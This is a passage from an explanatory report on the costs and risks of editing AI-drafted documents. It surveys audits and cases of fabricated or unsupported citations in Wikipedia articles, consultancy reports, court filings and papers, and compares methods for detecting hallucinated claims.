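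Lijo weighs the time saved against the extra errors by dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate. The consultants with the introduction saved 11.5 minutes each, and their chance of a wrong answer rose by 24.5 percentage points, so the break-even time for correcting an error is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes. For those without it, the break-even time is about 49 minutes. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could discover and undo a wrong recommendation faster than that, which is unlikely for advice on a company's strategy.

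Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to over-reliance. This is plausible, but the consultants may also have checked little because a mistake in an experiment would have few consequences for them. Lijo notes that the two explanations can't be distinguished using the published data. The result also doesn't show how often current models are given tasks they would fail, since the researchers chose this task because GPT-4 would fail it.

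### How much of a draft would the editor keep?

In the Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a doctor or nurse would have to change in a model's reply to a patient message. Most of the study's 146,000 conversations were training material, and the test sets had 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician had written. The researchers then measured the share of the draft the clinician could keep and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained.

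The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what such replies should cover, scored 20% on the first measure and 43% on the second. The clinician would therefore delete about four-fifths of the draft and still write more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures to estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with writing the reply from scratch.

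For comparison, a reply by another clinician scored only 24% when used as the draft. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, and many would accept a reasonable reply that they wouldn't have written themselves. The method therefore probably overstates how much they would change. It also leaves out the time they would need to read the draft and decide what was missing, and nobody measured their editing time.

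A draft can leave out something short but important. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux and reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Adding that question takes a few seconds, but the doctor has to think about the case independently of the draft to know that it is missing.

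### Why ease of checking can matter more than accuracy

In Lijo's example, suppose a developer could either make the model ten times as accurate or make its errors ten times as quick to find. Starting from a draft with a 10% chance of an error, the results would be:

| | Checking and repairs | Chance that an error escapes | Total, including later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 13.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
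| Ten times as accurate | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| Errors ten times as quick to find | 3.4 minutes | 0.08% | 3.9 minutes |

Lijo predicts that greater accuracy saves the editor more time than easier checking does, but that easier checking produces a more reliable document and a lower total because the editor can be much more thorough. This prediction has not been tested on people, and it no longer holds once a model is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile.

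Accurate citations that give the page and quote the sentence make a draft easier to check, which can determine whether it is worth using at all. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of an error. If finding the error takes five minutes on average, the shortest possible total, including time lost later to missed errors, is about 26 minutes. If finding it takes two hours of research, the shortest total is about 170 minutes, and an error still escapes one time in five. Someone who could write the same page in 90 minutes with a 2% chance of an error would need about 102 minutes in total. That person would save time by editing the draft in the first case and writing the page by hand in the second, although the model is equally accurate in both.

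## What has been found in published documents drafted by AI?

Most evidence of errors in published documents comes from people noticing mistakes, as when a judge cannot find a cited case. Thousands of such mistakes have now been found, but they are a poor guide to how often drafts contain errors. A better source is an audit by Wiki Education, an American nonprofit that trains students and other newcomers to write for Wikipedia. Its staff checked every new article from their programmes that looked AI-written against the sources it cited.

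### The Wiki Education audit

Wiki Education brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff kept finding signs of generated text in participants' articles, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix this formatting, so the staff wanted to know whether the text was accurate. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how they checked.

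Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, listed all 3,078 new articles that the programmes had produced since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 178 (5.8%). None dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the share flagged rose from term to term after that. About half the staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

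Only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12) cited invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant-looking sources for claims that those sources did not support. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

Checking only that the links worked would have revealed few of the problems, as in the tests of research agents. Wiki Education reports that most of the edits it later removed seemed acceptable on a quick review.

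Wiki Education's staff could not tell which of the unsupported claims were true. They moved recent articles back to sandboxes (practice pages outside the encyclopedia), cut others to short stubs, and proposed deleting those they could not save. Other Wikipedia editors reversed several of these proposals. The clean-up probably took far more time than the participants had spent creating the articles, and Wiki Education concludes that its staff could have researched and written the articles faster than they could verify them. This is plausible because confirming that a source lacks a claim can take a long time, but nobody timed either task.

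The audit staff checked only the flagged articles, so there is no comparable figure for the other 2,900. The detector picks out text that still looks generated, so it may have missed drafts that participants rewrote thoroughly. The results therefore probably describe lightly edited drafts better than carefully edited ones.

False alarms seem to be a smaller problem. Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University are studying the student programme with Ross and Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi. They gave Pangram student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, without the dates, and it correctly classified them all as human-written. It made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. The share of flagged articles is also not unusual for Wikipedia. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a study of software that detects generated text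 on Wikipedia, cites a 2024 estimate that roughly 5% of new articles may be AI-generated.

### What changed after the audit

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through the AI detector Pangram almost as they made them. Participants got an automatic email if their text was flagged, and a new training module included a rule never to paste chatbot output into Wikipedia.

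Checking every reference by hand would have been impractical. According to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026), students added 49,500 references that term. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| AI alerts in the second half of 2025 | 1,406 |
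| Alerts for text in live articles | 314 (22%) |
| New editors in autumn 2025 | 6,357 |
| Editors with more than one alert | 217 (3%) |
| Editors with an alert for a live article | 5% |
| Share Wiki Education had expected to add AI text to articles | about 25% |

The 5% is far below the expected 25%, but the 25% was projected from earlier terms and there was no comparison group. Some participants may also have become better at hiding AI text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update six months after the first post, says the organisation has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses. It also reports that the share of student content flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. That figure is not comparable with the 5%, because the 5% counts people and covers only live articles.

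Staff treat a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof that AI wrote it. They remove the text from the live article and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it came from. If the participant can do this, they may restore the text. Many instructors who tried to verify flagged work, including work that students swore they had written themselves, found the same problem that the audit had found. English Wikipedia has since banned adding chatbot text to articles, in a March 2026 guideline.

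### Consultancy and government reports

Wiki Education searched for its own errors. In the best-known cases from consultancies and governments, outsiders found the errors after publication, and the organisations have disclosed much less than Wiki Education has about how they produced and checked the text.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report from Deloitte that had cost about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, told news outlets that it was full of fabricated references. Fortune (2025) reported that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte reviewed the report, confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, and agreed to a partial refund. The corrected version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service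 that runs OpenAI's models. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be reasonable if the recommendations rested on other evidence, but if a claim's only source was invented, replacing the footnote does not show that anyone had grounds for it.

The problems in KPMG's October 2025 report on AI agents and customer service went beyond its references. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its descriptions of how they used AI were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

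GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found only five accurate. According to Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, GPTZero classed 28 of the others as distorted and 12 as too vague to check. Moon also reports that GPTZero judged about half of the report's claims false or misattributed. GPTZero sells the checking tool it used, so it has an interest in finding errors, but the *Financial Times* verified its findings. The four organisations' denials are also independent evidence that the report was wrong about them, though they don't show that AI caused the errors.

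KPMG said it was investigating and that it expects staff to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content". The statement leaves open whether anyone reviewed this report. The Next Web concludes that organisations in such cases skip verification, which would mean nobody properly edited the AI's draft. Someone may instead have reviewed the text and missed the errors, as most of the physicians did in the experiment with patient messages.

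A simple calculation supports the first explanation for KPMG. If only five of the 45 citations were accurate, a reviewer who checked two at random against their sources had a 99% chance of finding at least one problem. Probably nobody did this, though a reviewer might have read the report several times without opening a source.

South Africa's government withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of the document's 67 academic citations turned out to be AI fabrications. If only six were fabricated, a spot check of five random citations would have had a 62% chance of missing them all.

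EY, another large consultancy, withdrew a report on loyalty programmes in May 2026. According to GPTZero, most of its citations were invented.

| Document | Errors reported | What the organisation admitted or did |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Nonexistent papers and an invented court quotation | Confirmed incorrect references, disclosed AI use and agreed to a partial refund |
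| KPMG's report on AI agents | False descriptions of organisations; five of 45 citations accurate | Withdrew it and began an investigation |
| EY's report on loyalty programmes | Mostly invented citations, by GPTZero's count | Withdrew it |
| South Africa's AI policy | At least six of 67 academic citations invented | Withdrew it |

### Court filings

Courts provide the largest collection of examples, because the other side has a reason to look up every citation and judges often describe the problem in a public decision. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated content. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. By late November 2026 it was 2,334, according to *Meet the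 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The total has more than tripled in 11 months, yet the number of new cases per quarter has been falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

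Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. It held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way, although the third quarter would need about 90 more cases to match the first.

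Filings also misrepresent real cases. Charlotin's entry for a UK immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated authority and four real ones that the filing described wrongly. Better models and automatic citation checkers can remove invented cases more easily than misrepresentations, so many misrepresentations could remain even if invented cases become rarer. Most of the flagged Wikipedia articles similarly had real sources but unsupported claims.

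Lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted a corrected brief after one of their court filings was found to cite fake cases. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that the corrected brief contained more fake cases. Errors can evidently survive a second review, even by lawyers who know what kind of error to look for and that people will be checking.

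AI drafts can contain invented facts as well as invented law. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed a document containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). Searching a legal database would not have revealed the error, because the only way to check testimony is to read the trial record.

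### References in scientific papers

Invented citations have passed peer review at academic conferences. Fortune (2026) reported in January that GPTZero had found hundreds of them in at least 53 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Each paper had passed three or more reviewers. The conference had accepted more than 5,000 papers, so at least about 1% of them contained an invented citation.

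Some of the references had a nonexistent author, title or journal. Others combined details from several real papers or slightly altered a real reference, for example by expanding an author's initials into a guessed first name. Slight changes are weaker evidence of AI use, because people also copy references carelessly. The reviewers' failure to catch the false references is understandable, since their main job is to judge the research. An invented reference shows that nobody, including the authors, looked it up before publication, but it doesn't show that the paper's results are wrong.

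### What the cases can show

These cases prove that errors survive review, including expert review and review after a warning. They don't reveal how often this happens. The number of known cases depends on three other numbers:

known cases = N × r × f

Here N is the number of AI-drafted documents, r is the share that contain a serious error, and f is the share of those errors that someone notices and reports. Nobody knows N, r or f for court filings. The following invented combinations would all produce about 2,300 cases, close to the total in Charlotin's database:

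| AI-drafted filings (N) | Share with a serious error (r) | Share noticed and reported (f) | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23% | 10% | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 50% | 2,300 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.3% | 1% | 2,300 |

The error rate in the first row is 50 times the rate in the second. Adding more cases to the database would not settle which rate is closer to the truth, because sound documents never enter it. Estimating a rate requires checking a sample that includes sound documents. Researchers have done this for legal search tools, but not for real filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools that retrieve real legal sources still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

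Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. A fall in the number of cases could mean that fewer filings contain errors, or that judges have stopped writing about a familiar problem. It is unlikely to mean that fewer people are using AI, so Charlotin's explanation is reasonable, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a cited judgment and find that it doesn't exist, but showing that a real source doesn't contain a claim requires reading the source. KPMG's errors came to light partly because the organisations it described could say what they were really doing. A wrong count of corroded cables in the council's briefing on the Aldermere footbridge wouldn't be exposed this way, because the error is about a bridge, not an organisation. When Wiki Education's staff read the sources themselves, they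 found unsupported claims in about ten times as many articles as contained invented sources.

The origin of an invented citation may be unknown. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, a brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted not checking the citations well enough and could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It did not decide whether AI was involved, because lawyers must verify their citations either way.

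Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that do not establish where the false citations came from. The entry's summary was correct and accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but classifying the case as an AI incident was unsupported.

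A lawyer's denial does not rule out AI use either. Earlier that year, the Nebraska Supreme Court had dealt with a similar brief in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. At a hearing in February, a justice asked the lawyer whether he had used AI, and he said he had not. Days later he admitted that he had, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. The court struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. The two cases together show why a tracker needs an "unknown" category, though it would be wrong to assume from *Prososki* that the lawyer in *State v. Smith* was also lying.

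*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and Lee states that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns that these shares cannot be used to compare the groups' error rates, since that would require knowing how many documents each group filed.

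AI can also introduce an error into a document it didn't draft. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent, and that it understood the reference to have come from an AI answer shown during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). If the *Guardian* is right, this was a research error in a document that a person may have written entirely, so it is not evidence about drafting with AI and then editing.

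### How often do people cite sources wrongly?

People also attribute claims to sources that do not contain them, so the errors in AI drafts should be compared with a human baseline. The best evidence for that baseline comes from medicine, where researchers have repeatedly sampled citations from journal articles and checked whether the cited work supports the statement. They call this quotation accuracy, although most of the "quotations" are paraphrases.

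*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. In 11.9% the error was major, meaning roughly that the source failed to support the claim or contradicted it. Their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It estimates lower rates, 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones, but found no significant improvement over time. Most of this literature predates language models, so these rates mostly reflect errors people made without them.

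Set beside the citation test by Onweller and colleagues, the human figures are better than the models' but far from perfect:

| Text | Citations that failed |
|---|---|
| Medical articles, major errors only | 8.0% |
| Medical articles, all errors | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's answers to research questions | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4's answers to research questions | 52.3% |

The gap between the best model and the medical authors is modest, and some of it may come from differences in method. People judged the medical citations, while software judged the models' citations, probably somewhat harshly. The medical articles had also been edited and peer reviewed, whereas the models' answers were raw drafts.

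The Wikipedia audit found unsupported claims in more than two-thirds of the flagged articles, but the human baseline suggests that this does not, on its own, show that they were worse than human work. If an article has ten citations, each with an independent 16.9% chance of an error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.831¹⁰, or about 84%. Even counting only major errors, it is 57%.

The number of failures within each article is much stronger evidence. In most of the articles that Pangram flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed. At the same human error rate, the chance that nine or more of ten citations would be wrong is about one in a million. A careless author's errors would cluster, so the real chance is higher, but clustering could hardly make such articles the usual result.

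However, students writing their first encyclopedia article may cite less accurately than medical researchers. Wiki Education could measure how accurately its students cited before ChatGPT by having staff check a random sample of articles from that period in the same way, preferably without knowing which articles were old and which Pangram had flagged.

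## Can software find the unsupported claims?

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking 178 articles by hand. Software that picked out the doubtful claims would have shown them where to start. Pangram can't do this because it estimates whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is accurate. Other programs look for unsupported claims by comparing each claim with a source, asking the model again and measuring how much its answers differ, or analyzing the model's internal activity. All of them miss some errors and raise false alarms.

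### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a draft contains 120 claims, 4 of them wrong, and a detector finds 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong claims | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 116 sound claims | 11.6 | 104.4 |

The editor gets about 15 flags, of which 3 mark real errors and 12 are false alarms, and about one error goes unflagged. The flags are still a great help, since checking 15 claims at random would find only half an error on average. But if the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it flags all four errors is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

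Most of the alarms are false because the draft has 29 sound claims for every wrong one. In a bad draft with 30 wrong claims, the same detector would raise 24 true alarms and 9 false ones. As models become more accurate, a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false unless the detectors improve too. The number of alarms is also a poor measure of a draft's quality, since the detector flags 12% of the claims here although only 3% are wrong.

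### Comparing each claim with a source

The first kind of detector needs a source text. The software splits the draft into claims, pairs each one with a passage from the source, estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, and flags the claim if that probability is below a threshold. Some of these detectors are entailment models, which are usually small models trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Other detectors are general language models used as judges, given the source, the claim and instructions.

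LLM-AggreFact, a public test of such detectors, has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People have labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The test's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a detector catches and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Random guessing scores 50%, and the detector in the example above would score 85%.

The best real detectors do somewhat worse. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for a system sold by the company they founded, which is level with the best published result in November 2026. Their system puts questions about each part of a claim to two fast models from different companies. It consults a third, slower model unless the first two are both confident that the source supports the claim. The table applies the system's measured rates to the draft with 4 wrong claims out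 of 120:

| Test material | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 datasets | 77% | 18% | 3.1 | 21 |
| Summaries of full-length news articles | 58% | 5% | 2.3 | 6 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60% | 40% | 2.4 | 46 |

The news summaries are the closest of the three to a briefing written from a long report. They are mostly right, with an occasional wrong detail. The system caught 33 of their 57 unsupported claims, while one of the two fast models caught only 21 when it judged each claim in a single reading. Several of the system's gains came from checking a summary one sentence at a time, so it is worth giving a detector single claims instead of whole paragraphs. On ExpertQA, all the leading detectors scored about 60%, not much better than guessing.

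Finding the exact words that are unsupported is harder than finding the sentence that contains them. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods on 6,461 generated texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported text that is flagged). GPT-5 mini, given suitable instructions, was the best method overall at finding faulty sentences, with an F1 of 0.69, but it scored only 0.50 at finding the exact words.

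Detectors trained on one kind of text did badly on others. One was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers and summaries paired with their source documents. It scored 0.87 on RAGTruth's question answering but about 0.35 on biographies, where GPT-5 mini scored 0.53. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an editor unless the vendor tested on documents similar to the editor's own. Huang and Lane also found mistakes and unclear boundaries in the human labels, which make all these scores less certain.

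Two detectors can also disagree about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two of them on 2,000 generated claims. An entailment model called MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and a language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. An editor using MiniCheck would have 576 claims to check, compared with 220 for an editor using the language model. The study concludes that its measurements cannot establish the true rate of unsupported claims.

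### Finding the right number in the wrong place

A detector can wrongly accept a claim because the claim's figure appears somewhere in the source. Suppose the draft briefing on the Aldermere footbridge reports corrosion in three cables, and the inspection report mentions three visits to the site. A program that only searches for the number three will find it in the report and accept the claim about the cables.

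Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this problem in research papers written by AI agents. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker also examines the words around a number to see whether they identify the right result. People could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved (92%) to the right source. But it approved only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound claims, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The researchers recommend using the checker and the model together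 and sending unverified claims to a person, because a claim that software cannot verify may still be true.

### Asking the model again

The second kind of detector needs no source. It relies on the idea that a model asked the same question several times tends to repeat an answer it has learned and vary one it makes up. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday.

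SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, was an early method for detecting hallucinations. According to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), it has the model produce several responses and measures how consistent they are with each other. A sentence that the other responses contradict is more likely to be a hallucination. The method scores whole sentences, so it can't show which part of a sentence is wrong.

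Semantic entropy, which became well known in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose the software asks ten times when the Aldermere footbridge opened:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
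|---|---|
| 1931 ten times | 0 |
| 1931 four times, 1928 three times, 1934 twice, 1940 once | 1.28 |
| 1928 ten times | 0 |

The method would correctly flag the second row. It would not flag the third, although every answer there is wrong, because it detects inconsistency and the wrong answers are consistent with one another.

Semantic entropy also works less well on long texts. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.81 on trivia answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, but only 0.71 on the model's long texts.

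Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on four tasks. None was reliable across all the tasks and models. The best measure for one task was often poor for another, so users would have to test a measure on their own kind of text first. The three models were small and old, so the exact scores are less relevant to drafts from current models.

### Reading the model's internal activity

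The third kind of detector is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text and estimates whether each word is part of an error. Obeso and colleagues built probes for long texts in three steps:

1. A model wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each of these details as supported or not.
3. The probe learned to predict the labels from the model's internal activity.

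A finished probe needs no web search and can flag a doubtful name as soon as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues compared how many hallucinated details each method found in Llama-3.3-70B's output if it was allowed to flag 10% of the sound ones:

| Method | Long texts | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 55% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 86% |
| Probe that also adjusts the model | 72% | 95% |

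The best probe had an AUC of 0.90 on long texts, and its results come close to those of the detector in the example of 120 claims. However, its measured accuracy is approximate because the labels came from an automatic process. In a test with planted errors, that process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues consider the probe too unreliable for practical use. When they used probes to make models decline doubtful questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

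Probes are designed to detect invented details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. If a draft credits the footbridge to a real engineer who designed a different bridge, it contains no invented name to detect. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have. Users can instead run the text through an open model and probe that model's activity. In tests with five open models, probing a different model from the one that wrote the text worked almost as well. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model being probed lacked the relevant knowledge. A small open model may therefore be a weak checker of text from a leading commercial one.

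Probes have also done badly at detecting departures from a supplied source. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, most of which use the model's internal activity or repeated answers. On RAGTruth, where a response has to match its source documents, every method had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57, about chance. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which reads the source, had a balanced accuracy of 88% on material from the same collection. The two measures differ, but chance is 50% for both, and the gap is large. An editor who has the sources should choose a detector that reads them.

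### Why answer length can match an elaborate detector

*The Illusion of Progress* compared several elaborate detectors with a very simple one, the average length of the model's answers when asked the same question several times. These are the average AUCs on three sets of short factual questions:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
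| Eigenscore (how much internal activity varies between answers) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Average answer length | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Answer length beat two of the three elaborate methods on Mistral and was not far behind on Llama. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is somewhat informative. But the study also found that a common way of marking answers makes detectors look better than they are.

Many studies score answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the overlap is below a threshold, the answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a bridge is "1931" and a model replies with a correct 120-word paragraph on the bridge's history. Most of its words are not in the reference, so the paragraph scores low and counts as a hallucination. In one study, answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold,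 whether or not they were right. A detector that responded only to length would therefore seem good at finding errors.

The researchers then had a language model mark the answers by meaning, and its marks agreed much better with human judgments. Under this marking, perplexity's AUC for Mistral fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one set of questions. In another test, repeating the sentences in the answers without changing the facts raised the measured AUC from 0.85 to 0.96.

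Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different flaw in four of the six benchmarks they examined. The model's input contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector could learn to recognise differences in wording. On one benchmark, a program that only compared the words of the two answers reached an AUC of 0.98. High scores in older papers are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a new draft. A sensible first test is whether the detector beats a trivial rule such as "distrust the longer answer". Even if that rule scored well, it would be little help to someone editing a single draft, because length doesn't show which of the draft's 120 claims are wrong.

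### Language models as reviewers

An editor can also ask a language model to review the whole draft. Alharbi tested this in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026) by planting 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to an AI conference. Each manuscript still contained evidence that contradicted its planted errors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts.

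With an ordinary request for a review, they found 12.1% of the errors. An added instruction to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results, raised this to 22.2%. The catch rate varied greatly by type of error. These are results for ordinary reviews of the text without its figures:

| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid statistical claim, such as calling a result with p = 0.08 significant | 28% | 67% |
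| A number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results | 1% | 36% |
| An effect described in the wrong direction | 0% | 0% |

The models did best on errors that look wrong on their own. They did less well on errors that can only be found by checking the tables, such as an effect reported in the wrong direction ("accuracy degrades with depth" when the tables show an improvement).

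The two models found fewer errors when they were given the figures, and neither could reliably catch a false description of a figure by looking at it. Half of the reviews they wrote without being given the figures described figures anyway. The models also gave an average score of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, compared with the humans' 3.4. A favourable review from such a model is therefore almost no evidence that a draft is sound.

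These are older models, and better reviewers exist. Several reviewers together caught 93 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, but that test used different errors and combined the reviewers' results, so the gap doesn't measure progress alone. Neither figure includes false alarms, which an editor would also have to check. Alharbi's result is a good reason to ask any reviewer for specific comparisons, such as "check every figure in the summary against the tables", instead of a general opinion.

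### Checking that references exist

It is much easier to check whether a web page exists than whether it supports a claim. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that requests each link in a text and labels it live, disappeared or probably invented, using the same Wayback Machine test as their own study. If the result is unclear, for example because the request was blocked, it labels the link unknown.

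Three models used the program to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions:

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The models still had to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links failed.

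The status of between 10% and 20% of links was unknown, mostly because of blocked requests, paywalls and timeouts. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate held for every model, another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead without any warning.

Replacing dead links is the most successful automatic correction in the evidence, but it corrects only the reference. The new link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, as GPT-5.4's links often did in Onweller and colleagues' test. The replacement can even make an unsupported claim harder to spot, because a dead link is an obvious sign of trouble.

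### What highlights do to human editors

A detector's flags help only if editors respond to them well. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom edited machine translations in the main experiment. Some saw no highlights. The others saw possible errors highlighted by one of three methods: using a trained detector, using the translation model's own uncertainty, or marking the places that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

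None of the highlights made editors consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked up to twice as slowly on medical texts as they did on similar texts without highlights, but two-thirds worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. Passages with more highlighting took longer to edit. Only six translators used each type of highlighting, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. But even the highlights based on other professionals' edits, meant to represent a nearly ideal detector, had only modestly different effects from the automatic ones, so better detection alone may not save much editing time.

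Highlighting evidence may be more useful than highlighting suspected errors. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which the model highlighted the facts it had taken from the question, and people checked these answers faster than plain ones. It also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved time and poor ones made people less accurate. If the software marked the relevant sentence in the inspection report, an editor could compare the number of cables at once. With only a warning colour on the draft, the editor would still have to find that sentence.

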